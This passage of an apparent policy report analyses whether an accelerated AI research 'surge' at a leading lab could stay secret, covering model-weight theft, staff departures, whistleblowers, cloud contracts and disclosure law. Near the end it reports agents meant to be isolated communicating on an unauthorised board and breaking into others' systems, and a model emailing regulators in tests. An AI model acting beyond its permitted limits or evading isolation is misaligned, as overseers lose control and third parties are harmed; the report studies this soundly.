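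The government then turned to sanctions, which do not require a jury verdict. According to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, accusing it of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from the theft of trade secrets. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that it said had given Zhisuan seed money, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

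The case is better evidence of how long a theft can go on than of what states do. More than 21 months passed between Ding's first upload and his indictment. He copied files for almost a year, and he could still download them in December 2023. Google eventually detected and reported the theft, but a surge in which software efficiency doubled ten times could have started and finished between the first upload and the indictment. Ding was not especially careful, either. In his August ruling, the judge used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google has presumably improved its security since 2022, and companies now guard their secrets with AI theft in mind. But a trained agent with a state's support would also make fewer mistakes than Ding did.

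Proving a state's role is hard outside AI as well. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the Justice Department, in July 2026, dropped its case against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned enterprise, and three of its subsidiaries. In February 2026, the State Department sanctioned a Russian broker and two companies over trade secrets stolen from an American firm. This was the first use of a law on the theft of intellectual property, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Court records are a poor way to count thefts by states, because a case can fail or never be brought even when a state was behind the theft.

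### How much the silence about stolen weights means

Whether the absence of any publicly known theft of a leading company's unreleased weights is reassuring depends on how likely such a theft would be to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already taken a leading company's weights, and that the public would have heard about such a theft with a probability of 20%. The silence should then lower the estimate only to

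0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%.

If there was an 80% chance that the public would have heard about a theft, the same silence lowers the probability that one happened to about 8%. The lower estimate of the chance that the public would have heard seems closer to the truth. A state that holds a copy has good reason to keep quiet, the company may not know, and a government that finds out may classify what it learns. The public learned that a group had used Mythos Preview without permission because somebody told Bloomberg, but spies wouldn't demonstrate their access to journalists.

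The models that Chinese companies release could also show signs of theft. These models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which would be unlikely if the companies regularly received the newest American weights. The lag is much weaker evidence about what an intelligence service holds. The service might use a stolen model for its own hacking and never share it with a commercial developer, partly because a sudden jump in that developer's products would reveal the theft.

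Without records, people who know the industry have offered guesses. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports a podcast interview with Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026. Coxon said that Chinese spies were already inside both companies and, when asked how sure he was, answered "90% sure". He gave no evidence for this opinion. He did have first-hand experience of how the companies hire, and he describes their vetting as minimal. That supports the view that a spy could get in, but it does not show that one has. As far as is publicly known, he did not work in counterintelligence, and he has a reason to state the danger strongly because he wants much stricter vetting.

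The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar claim in 2024, which Aschenbrenner quotes. He assumed that American AI companies were "fully penetrated" and that China received their research and code every night. Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. No public evidence confirms that this happened or rules it out. Predictions of secret theft are hard to check, and the people who make them seldom have to withdraw them.

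### What a stolen copy would be worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Romeo Dean's security forecast for *AI 2027* as an attempt to estimate what a particular theft would be worth, which they do not estimate themselves. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Dean and his co-authors published in April 2025, China steals the weights of the leading American company's best model in February 2027, a month after the model triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress. The scenario details one way things could go, so the date does not reflect a measured probability. However, the scenario places the theft near the start of the surge, when the model has become valuable and security has not yet caught up.

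A simple model can show what the thief gains. Suppose that the leader's surge begins at five times the ordinary pace, so that its software doubles in efficiency every 1.8 months, and that r = 1, which keeps this doubling time constant. In month three a state takes a copy. It has a tenth of the leader's chips and gets the insights along with the weights, which is generous to the thief. In the model, AI researchers do all the work and research goes at a speed proportional to the number of chips, so the thief needs ten months to do what the leader does in one. If c is the thief's chips as a share of the leader's and m is the month of the theft, then in month t the thief has reached the point where the leader was in month

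m + c × (t − m).

In month 12, the thief is where the leader was in month 3.9, whatever the value of r, because having fewer chips makes the thief follow the same path more slowly. The table gives software efficiency as a multiple of the leader's at the start of the surge.

| Month of the surge | Leader's software | Thief's software | Leader's advantage in software | Leader's advantage counting chips |
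|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 28 |
| 9 | 32 | 4.0 | 8 | 80 |
| 12 | 102 | 4.5 | 23 | about 230 |

On the day of the theft, the copy is as good as the leader's model, and the thief's only disadvantage is in chips. Three months later, the leader's software is nearly three times as efficient as the copy, and by month 12 the copy does little to help the thief catch up. This gap depends heavily on r. The leader's software advantage in month 12 is a factor of about 7 at r = 0.8 and nearly 500 at r = 1.2.

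The copy keeps its value for much longer when compared with what the thief would have had without it. If the thief's own developers were four months behind when the surge began and continued at the ordinary pace, they would reach the stolen model's level in month 19, so the theft would save them 16 months. In month 12, they would have software at 4.5 on the table's scale with the copy, compared with 1.9 without it. A state may therefore judge the theft differently depending on whether it wants to overtake the leader or only to improve its own position. In month 12, the copy can still do the same hacking or weapons research as in month three, although defenders with newer models may by then have fixed many of the flaws it could find.

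Several simplifications affect these figures. If the thief took only the weights, its own improvements would come more slowly than the table shows. It might not have time to train a successor at all, because a training run that takes the leader two months would take twenty months on a tenth of the chips. The model leaves out the thief's human researchers, who would speed things up somewhat. It also assumes that the leader keeps the same pace, but a leader that discovered the theft might stop to rebuild its security, or its government might step in, and either would slow it down.

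A thief with more chips would keep up better. With half the leader's chips, it would reach 18 on the table's scale by month 12, and the leader would be less than six times ahead in software. With equal chips, it would stay level after the theft. Aschenbrenner's fear that the American lead would vanish is justified for a state that can match the leader's computing power, but much less so for one with a tenth of it.

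The example also assumes that the state steals only once. Software copied in month six would have been three times as efficient as software copied in month three, so a state with continuing access would do better to steal again. If it took a new copy every three months, the leader's software would never be more than about three times as efficient as its own, and only a shortage of chips would keep the state far behind.

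## Evidence on staff who move, talk or raise the alarm

Most people who carry a company's knowledge to its rivals break no law. They take a job at another AI company or talk to friends who work there. A few employees deliberately warn the public or the government. A new hire can bring a rival some of the methods behind a surge, which shortens C, the time until outsiders copy it. Talk and warnings mostly tell outsiders that a surge is under way, which shortens N, the time until they notice it.

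### How often staff move between AI companies

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, counted how many of the people AI companies hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the results, which convert into yearly losses if people leave at a steady rate.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year |
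|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts attrition among engineers at the largest technology companies at about 9% a year. Anthropic seems to lose people at about the same rate, and OpenAI perhaps twice as fast, though the figures for the AI companies and the large technology companies count different groups.

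The newest data come from Zeki, a British firm that followed 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios are less reliable than the retention figures. SignalFire, cited by OODA Loop, counted 2.68 hires per departure among Anthropic's engineers in 2025, about an eighth of Zeki's ratio.

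Many departing staff go straight to a competitor. Zeki found that 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. According to SignalFire's 2025 figures, about eight engineers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to one. If this still holds, Anthropic would hear about a surge at OpenAI through new hires much sooner than OpenAI would hear about one at Anthropic. Moves between OpenAI and Anthropic are still a small part of their hiring. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, OpenAI is not among the six companies that Anthropic hires from most, and Anthropic is not among OpenAI's top nine.

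A rival can also buy knowledge by hiring another company's researchers. In the summer of 2025, while Meta was recruiting for its new Superintelligence Labs, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's pay. A company that learned a competitor was in a surge would have far more reason to make such offers, and the researchers would know how much their knowledge was worth.

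Other departing staff start companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company took about three years to overtake GPT-4. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, raised $1.1 billion for his start-up in its first funding round. Founders leave with the methods but not the chips, so in the short run they probably threaten confinement less than people who join a rival with a large stock of compute.

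Secrecy may drive staff to leave. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun holding back some sensitive papers for six months to keep competitors from using them. Zeki's founder says that DeepMind's staff losses grew over the same period, and his researchers think the rule may have made it less attractive to scientists. Former staff also blame the shift towards commercial products, so it is hard to tell how much the rule contributed. A company that tightened secrecy during a surge could still expect some researchers to resent it and leave.

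### What people may take with them

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused since the nineteenth century to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Since 2024 its law has also voided such clauses when they were signed in another state. Employers can still sue over stolen trade secrets, but California courts won't block someone from taking a new job merely because they would inevitably use what they know. English courts do enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, which matters for DeepMind in London, and Fortune (2025) describes companies using strict ones to keep researchers. A clause lasting six months or a year could keep a researcher from joining a competitor for much of a surge.

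Economists have found that enforcing non-competes affects how people and knowledge move. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters elsewhere. Outside computing, Californians moved no more than other Americans, so California's law on non-competes can't be the whole explanation. Michigan provides a cleaner test because it began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors there changed employers less often afterwards, especially those with narrow specialties. Almeida and Kogut (1999) traced citations of important semiconductor patents and found that engineers who changed firms helped spread the knowledge, especially in Silicon Valley.

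None of these studies measured how long knowledge takes to spread. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals usually learned of a development decision within 12 to 18 months, and learned the details of a new product or process within about a year. At that speed, many of the surges in the growth models would be over before rivals understood them. AI researchers now probably share news much faster than manufacturers did in the 1980s, so a year is better treated as an upper estimate.

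Companies that have sued over departing staff have mostly failed to stop them. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that it had poached employees to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as finding that xAI had alleged no misconduct by OpenAI, only "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time."

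xAI's second attempt concentrated on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that version on 15 June 2026 and did not allow another. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she considered it routine to ask candidates about earlier work, and warned that otherwise employers might be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

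xAI is suing Li separately, which he contests, and the FBI is investigating him. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer whose comments Beck Reed Riden reproduces, thought in February that a successful prosecution would give xAI an official record of a theft. The question in a suit against OpenAI would then have been what OpenAI knew and when. The law therefore treats an individual who copies files much more harshly than a company that hires people and asks about their previous work.

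In a dispute that is still unresolved, Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over secrets that it says former employees took to help OpenAI build consumer devices. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, alleging that a man who had spent six months at OpenAI returned to Apple with details of an unreleased device. OpenAI and the former employees deny Apple's allegations, and Apple did not immediately comment on OpenAI's. OpenAI says 400 people have moved to it from Apple. Neither company's claim concerns how to train models. xAI's case took nine months to fail, so even a clear win would come too late to confine a surge.

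### How many people would know

In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, and Anders ask how far into the future a well-connected outsider would have to see to do as well as someone who joined a leading AI company. Shlegeris's median guess is 2.5 months, and company staff he asked gave similar answers. The guess covers information useful for making AI safe, not trade secrets, and he says he would like to see a proper survey. If AI progress ran at five times its ordinary pace, a delay of 2.5 months would hide more than a year of ordinary progress.

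He also thinks that knowing what a technical employee knows would probably close more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive. If so, information is not very tightly compartmentalised inside these companies. Anthropic employs about 5,300 people. If a third of them do technical work, some 1,800 would have a fair idea that research had sped up, since they would see it in their own work. The staff who told METR that they were about 12 times as productive were reporting such a speedup. Far fewer would know how any one method worked, perhaps the dozens that Aschenbrenner suggests.

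Information also spreads between companies through gossip. Shlegeris often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and researchers occasionally tell him things that look like important secrets. But gossip is patchy. For example, he has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew how it was training its first reasoning models. Rivals may therefore learn that something is happening well before they learn how it works. Shlegeris also expects gossip to dry up during an intelligence explosion.

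A rough calculation shows how much the number of people matters. Let K be the number who know, and p the chance that any one of them moves to a competitor within six months. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)^K.

SignalFire's retention figures imply that 5.4% of Anthropic's staff and 9.5% of OpenAI's leave within six months. If 60% of leavers join a competitor, as at DeepMind, then p, the share of staff who move to a competitor in that time, is about 3.3% at Anthropic and 5.7% at OpenAI.

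| People who know of the surge | Chance that none joins a competitor in six months, at Anthropic's rate | The same, at OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 55% |
| 50 | 19% | 5% |
| 200 | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 1,800 | practically zero | practically zero |

People at the centre of a surge would probably be less likely to leave than the average employee, because they would have the most interesting work and a large stake in its success. A company could also pay them to stay. But the calculation leaves out gossip, which can spread a secret without anyone changing jobs. On these figures, a secret shared by 200 people is unlikely to last six months. Even at a quarter of Anthropic's departure rate, the chance that none of them makes such a move in that time is only about 19%.

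### The legal position of someone who gives a warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, and that OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

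US law offers little protection to staff who report a surge in AI capability. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, write that federal law protects private-sector workers only when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal acts. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, protects warnings about safety only if the danger could involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A researcher who notices that research has become five times faster has not witnessed a crime, and would struggle to link the speed to a specific danger on that scale.

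The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would lower the threshold for protection to a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and would also cover former employees and contractors. Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senators have also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

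A duty to disclose might do more than a whistleblower law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. If the bill became law and a company hid a surge, an employee who reported it would be reporting a legal violation, and many existing statutes already protect such reports. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the bill's chances have probably improved, but it is not yet law.

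### Whether anyone would believe it

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when staff raise the alarm. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post went viral, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Within days, Amodei called for a slower pace, and other industry leaders agreed. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said that legislation could not be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

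A warning can attract a lot of attention without settling anything. Coxon gave his judgement of the danger but published no measurement that others could check. Outsiders got a figure for Anthropic's pace only from METR's November report. Warnings inside a company can fail as well. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives, to keep releases on schedule, dismissed employees' concerns about weak oversight of model testing.

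A warning about a surge would be more convincing if it came with internal benchmark scores, logs of agents' work or messages between managers. Taking this material could expose the person to a trade-secret suit. Federal law allows people to give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so a researcher worried about a lawful surge may have no safe way to hand over the proof. The company could dismiss a claim made without proof as AI hype. Privately alerting officials who can demand the records might work better than posting publicly, although the public would not hear the warning.

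### Whether an AI workforce would keep the secret better

Automation could remove most of the people from these calculations. A company might let a few dozen trusted researchers direct thousands of agents and move everyone else to commercial products, avoiding a noticeable wave of departures. AI systems could watch staff computers for attempted leaks and give each team only the information it needed. Agents can't resign or gossip with friends at a rival, and the company can read what they write, question them at will and wipe their memories after each task. If K fell from 1,800 to 10, then going by the table, the secret would have a good chance of lasting six months.

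This is the best argument that a surge could stay confined, but it does not fit the companies as they were in 2026. Zeki found that the number of researchers and engineers at Anthropic had been growing by about 152% a year. People still supervised the research done by Anthropic's agents.

Cutting people out too early would also slow the surge. If people still do a tenth of the work, the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. If the company then keeps only a fifth of them on the project, and they work no faster than before, their share takes five times as long and the limit falls to twofold. To reach tenfold with so small a group, AI would have to do 98% of the work. A small group therefore becomes practical late in a surge, when hundreds of people already know that it began. It could still keep secret any methods that the AI agents discover afterwards.

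Employees whom the company moved elsewhere would wonder why, but outsiders might not, because large technology companies have been cutting staff for other reasons. SignalFire notes that Cisco, which makes network equipment, cut about 4,000 jobs in a quarter of record revenue.

AI agents have a poor record of staying within limits. METR found that in the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI could read the messages, but that did not help until someone understood how serious they were and acted. A company watching tens of thousands of agents would have to rely on other AI systems to do most of the reading.

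There is no public evidence that any of these agents tried to reveal a company's secrets. They were pursuing their tasks, and outsiders noticed because the agents broke into other people's systems. This is evidence against the claim that a company can contain its agents, and weaker evidence that the agents would reveal secrets. An agent might still reveal them deliberately. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists when testers gave it tools, evidence of serious wrongdoing and instructions to act boldly. Those tests were contrived, and a company could train its agents not to behave this way.

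Agents whose memories are wiped after each task can't build on what they learned unless they leave notes and code behind, which a spy or a departing employee can copy. Deleting the notes too would protect the secret, but the company would then have trouble explaining its results or finding out what its agents had done.

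## Contracts and filings that let clouds, investors and suppliers see inside

Some companies have a contractual right to an AI developer's confidential information. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from larger technology companies. Several of those companies have also invested in the two developers, resell their models and train competing ones. A cloud company in this position could know about a surge, or hold a licence to the model behind it, without the public knowing. Listed companies also have to publish information about their business, so a supplier's filings can reveal activity that a customer wanted to keep private.

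### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and methods

Microsoft has the broadest published rights of this kind. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its rights long depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies changed this condition. At first, Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, but the charter included no test for when that had happened. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

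Microsoft and OpenAI's new agreement of October 2025 matters most for confinement. According to Microsoft's (2025) summary, its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, would end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies counted "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research. Microsoft therefore had a right to the kind of model that a company would keep in-house during a surge, along with the methods behind it.

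| Date | Models and products | Research methods and internal models | Role of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft is preferred partner for selling some of OpenAI's technology | Not published | Ends Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 | Not published in full | Not published | Reportedly defined by about $100 billion in profit |
| October 2025 | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2030 or verified AGI, whichever comes first | A panel has to verify OpenAI's declaration |
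| February 2026 | No change announced | No change announced | Definition and process unchanged |
| April 2026 | To 2032, no longer exclusive | Not mentioned | No longer affects payments |

Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's right to the internal models and methods just when they were most valuable. This would have given OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early in a surge and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. But ending Microsoft's access this way would have required OpenAI to announce its claim and the panel to examine the system, so more people would have learned of the surge.

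A right to a model is also less useful if its holder doesn't know the model exists. The published summary doesn't explain when OpenAI had to tell Microsoft about a new internal model, or whether Microsoft had to ask for it. If Microsoft had to ask, OpenAI could have withheld a model for a while by not mentioning it.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again on 27 April 2026, two months after a joint statement on OpenAI's website confirmed that the definition of AGI was unchanged. Microsoft (2026) says it keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also says OpenAI will continue to pay it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is dead, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

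That phrase covers only payments, though, and the announcement does not mention research rights. The October research terms may still apply, in which case somebody has to decide when OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft may have given up its research rights, or the companies may have changed them without announcing it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Microsoft would have a right to the models at the centre of a surge at OpenAI in 2027.

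The April agreement is probably the latest. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the change he describes matches April's. In late October, Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) still treated the April agreement as in force.

Microsoft could use what it learned. Since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it did so with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to stay under a compute limit, but that limit was far above what the leading models of the time needed. However, Microsoft owned about 24% of OpenAI in September 2026, so it would lose money if OpenAI's methods spread to other rivals. It would probably use the knowledge itself and keep a surge secret from everyone else. The surge would then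 no longer be confined to one company, but the public might not notice.

### Amazon and Google as Anthropic's investors, landlords and rivals

No published agreement gives Amazon or Google a licence to Anthropic's unreleased models. The public terms mostly concern money and sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and has an economic stake of roughly 9%. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. According to thezvi, Google and Amazon both hold these shares. They can't use them to vote out Anthropic's managers, but non-voting shareholders can still learn a lot about a company.

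Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's chips in Amazon's data centres, and also uses Google-designed chips. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's point that much of Anthropic's computing power therefore depends on companies that compete with it.

Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can also buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The cloud company bills the customer and keeps a fee, so it knows who uses Claude and how much. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". They would be among the first to notice if Anthropic withdrew a model from sale or rationed its use to free chips for research.

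Anthropic's engineers have also worked with Amazon's chip designers on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and have written some of the chip's low-level software. To make a chip faster for a particular customer, its designers have to know which calculations the customer's models spend most time on. That could reveal something about a model's design, though much less than a copy of its weights or training code would.

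The US Federal Trade Commission has seen more of these contracts than the public has. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff reported that the cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue and, in some cases, exclusivity or rights to be consulted. Developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff also concluded that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that other firms could not get.

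The study supports the idea that partners see more than outsiders, but it does not measure how much they learn about unreleased models. The Commission must protect confidential business information, so its staff described many of the terms in general language. The study also predates Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI and the long contracts that Anthropic signed in 2026.

Amazon now has a view of both companies. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that it would use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity through Amazon and work with Amazon on customised models for Amazon's own applications. If both developers run important work in Amazon's data centres, Amazon could compare how two leading rivals use the chips. Its contracts presumably forbid it to tell either developer what it learns about the other.

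### What the owner of the chips can observe

A company that runs models in someone else's data centre depends on the owner for electricity, cooling, network connections and often storage. Using any of these leaves records, and encryption hides only some of them.

| What the owner can observe | What it suggests | What encryption hides |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are running, and for how long | The rough size of a training run | Nothing |
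| Changes in electricity use | Whether chips are training a model or answering requests | Nothing |
| Traffic leaving the building | How much of the work is for customers | The content, but not the amount |
| Stored files | The model's size, and when the customer saved it | The content, but not the size or time |
| Data in the chips' memory | The model itself | The content, if the chips support encryption during use |

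Suppose that a customer uses 50,000 chips for 60 days, and that each chip can do 10^15 calculations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. The training run then uses about

50,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 10^26 calculations,

or five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Files give similar clues. A model with five trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up ten terabytes. Copies saved during training also contain temporary data, so the owner would have a rough upper limit on the model's size.

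Training and everyday use also differ in their patterns of electricity use. In training, thousands of chips calculate in step and then exchange results, so their electricity use rises and falls together. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described these swings in 2025 because they can strain power grids. Electricity use from customers' requests tends to follow the working day. AI agents doing research would keep chips busy overnight and send little data out of the building. A data center's owner could probably notice a large shift from customers to in-house research this way, though there is no public example of anyone doing so.

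The speed of progress is much harder to see. If the customer's software becomes twice as efficient, the chips stay just as busy and use about as much electricity, and their owner cannot measure useful work from outside. A software surge might therefore look like an ordinary month of heavy use.

To learn more, the owner would have to read the customer's data. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and data moving between machines, as long as the customer keeps the keys. But processors normally have to decrypt data to work on it, so someone who controls the machine could copy the model's weights from memory. Confidential computing largely prevents this. The hardware keeps the machine's owner from reading the protected memory and gives the customer cryptographic proof that the expected software is running. Nvidia has offered this on its main AI chips since the H100 generation.

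These protections are weakest against someone with physical access, which the owner of a data centre has. In 2025 academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could defeat equivalent protections on Intel and AMD processors. A cloud company is unlikely to spy deliberately, because if it were caught spying on one customer it would probably lose many others. A rogue employee at the data centre would care less about the company's reputation, and the developer's vetting and guards don't cover that person.

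### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

Anthropic rents chips from a direct competitor, SpaceX, whose AI arm (formerly the separate company xAI) develops the Grok models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic signed or amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026 for computing power based on Nvidia chips. The agreements are worth up to $120.5 billion and run into 2029. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, probably in December.

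SpaceX knows how much computing capacity Anthropic, a competitor, has bought from it, when that capacity will arrive and how heavily Anthropic uses it. SpaceX stated in its prospectus that it would train Grok 5 on the same computing resources, so the two companies' work may run side by side. The published description of the contract includes no guarantee that SpaceX keeps its staff away from Anthropic's work. But a prospectus only summarises a contract, and Anthropic is unlikely to have signed one without such protections.

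Anthropic also chooses what to run there. It could use the rented chips to serve released models to customers, and keep its most sensitive training in the highly restricted clusters it has built. Then SpaceX would have little chance of learning about unreleased models. Anthropic has not said publicly where it does its most secret work.

The contract pays SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, which is a strong financial reason to respect it. The incentive could change if SpaceX suspected that its customer was in a surge and about to leave Grok far behind. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice, though later amendments may have changed this. A surge through several generations of models would take far longer than that, so SpaceX could slow it by withdrawing the chips partway through, without copying anything.

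The contract became widely known because SpaceX was selling shares, not through a leak. SpaceX had to publish its prospectus before it listed in June, and did so at least four months before Anthropic published its own. Anthropic was still private and could not stop a supplier from disclosing a contract that mattered to the supplier's investors.

### What the law makes a company disclose

American securities law does not require a listed company to publish everything that would interest its shareholders. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), it held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if the omission makes something the company said misleading. No rule specifically requires a company to report how fast its research is going.

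Under rules that have applied for decades, companies must publish accounts every quarter and describe known trends likely to affect their results. They must report certain events within four business days, including major contracts outside their normal business. They can black out parts of contracts that they treat as confidential and that aren't important to investors, and they don't have to explain their technical methods. A company could therefore reveal how much it spends on research without revealing what it has discovered.

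As a listed company, Anthropic would very likely have to report a theft of its weights. Listed companies must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors, unless the attorney general delays the report for national security or public safety. The public therefore has a better chance of hearing about a theft than when Anthropic was private, provided the company detects it.

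Share trading could also expose a surge. Employees who know something important that the public does not are not allowed to trade the company's shares, and a speed-up of several times would almost certainly count. To keep a surge secret, a company would have to stop the employees who knew about it from selling. Banning only those employees would identify them to their colleagues, while banning everyone without giving a reason would make thousands of employees wonder why. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, but The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

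A listing also gives people a new reason to leak. Before Anthropic listed, someone who heard about a surge there could do little with the information unless they were a journalist or worked for a rival, but now they can buy shares. Trading on such a tip is usually illegal, but insider trading still happens in other industries. A sharp, unexplained rise in the share price could itself prompt questions.

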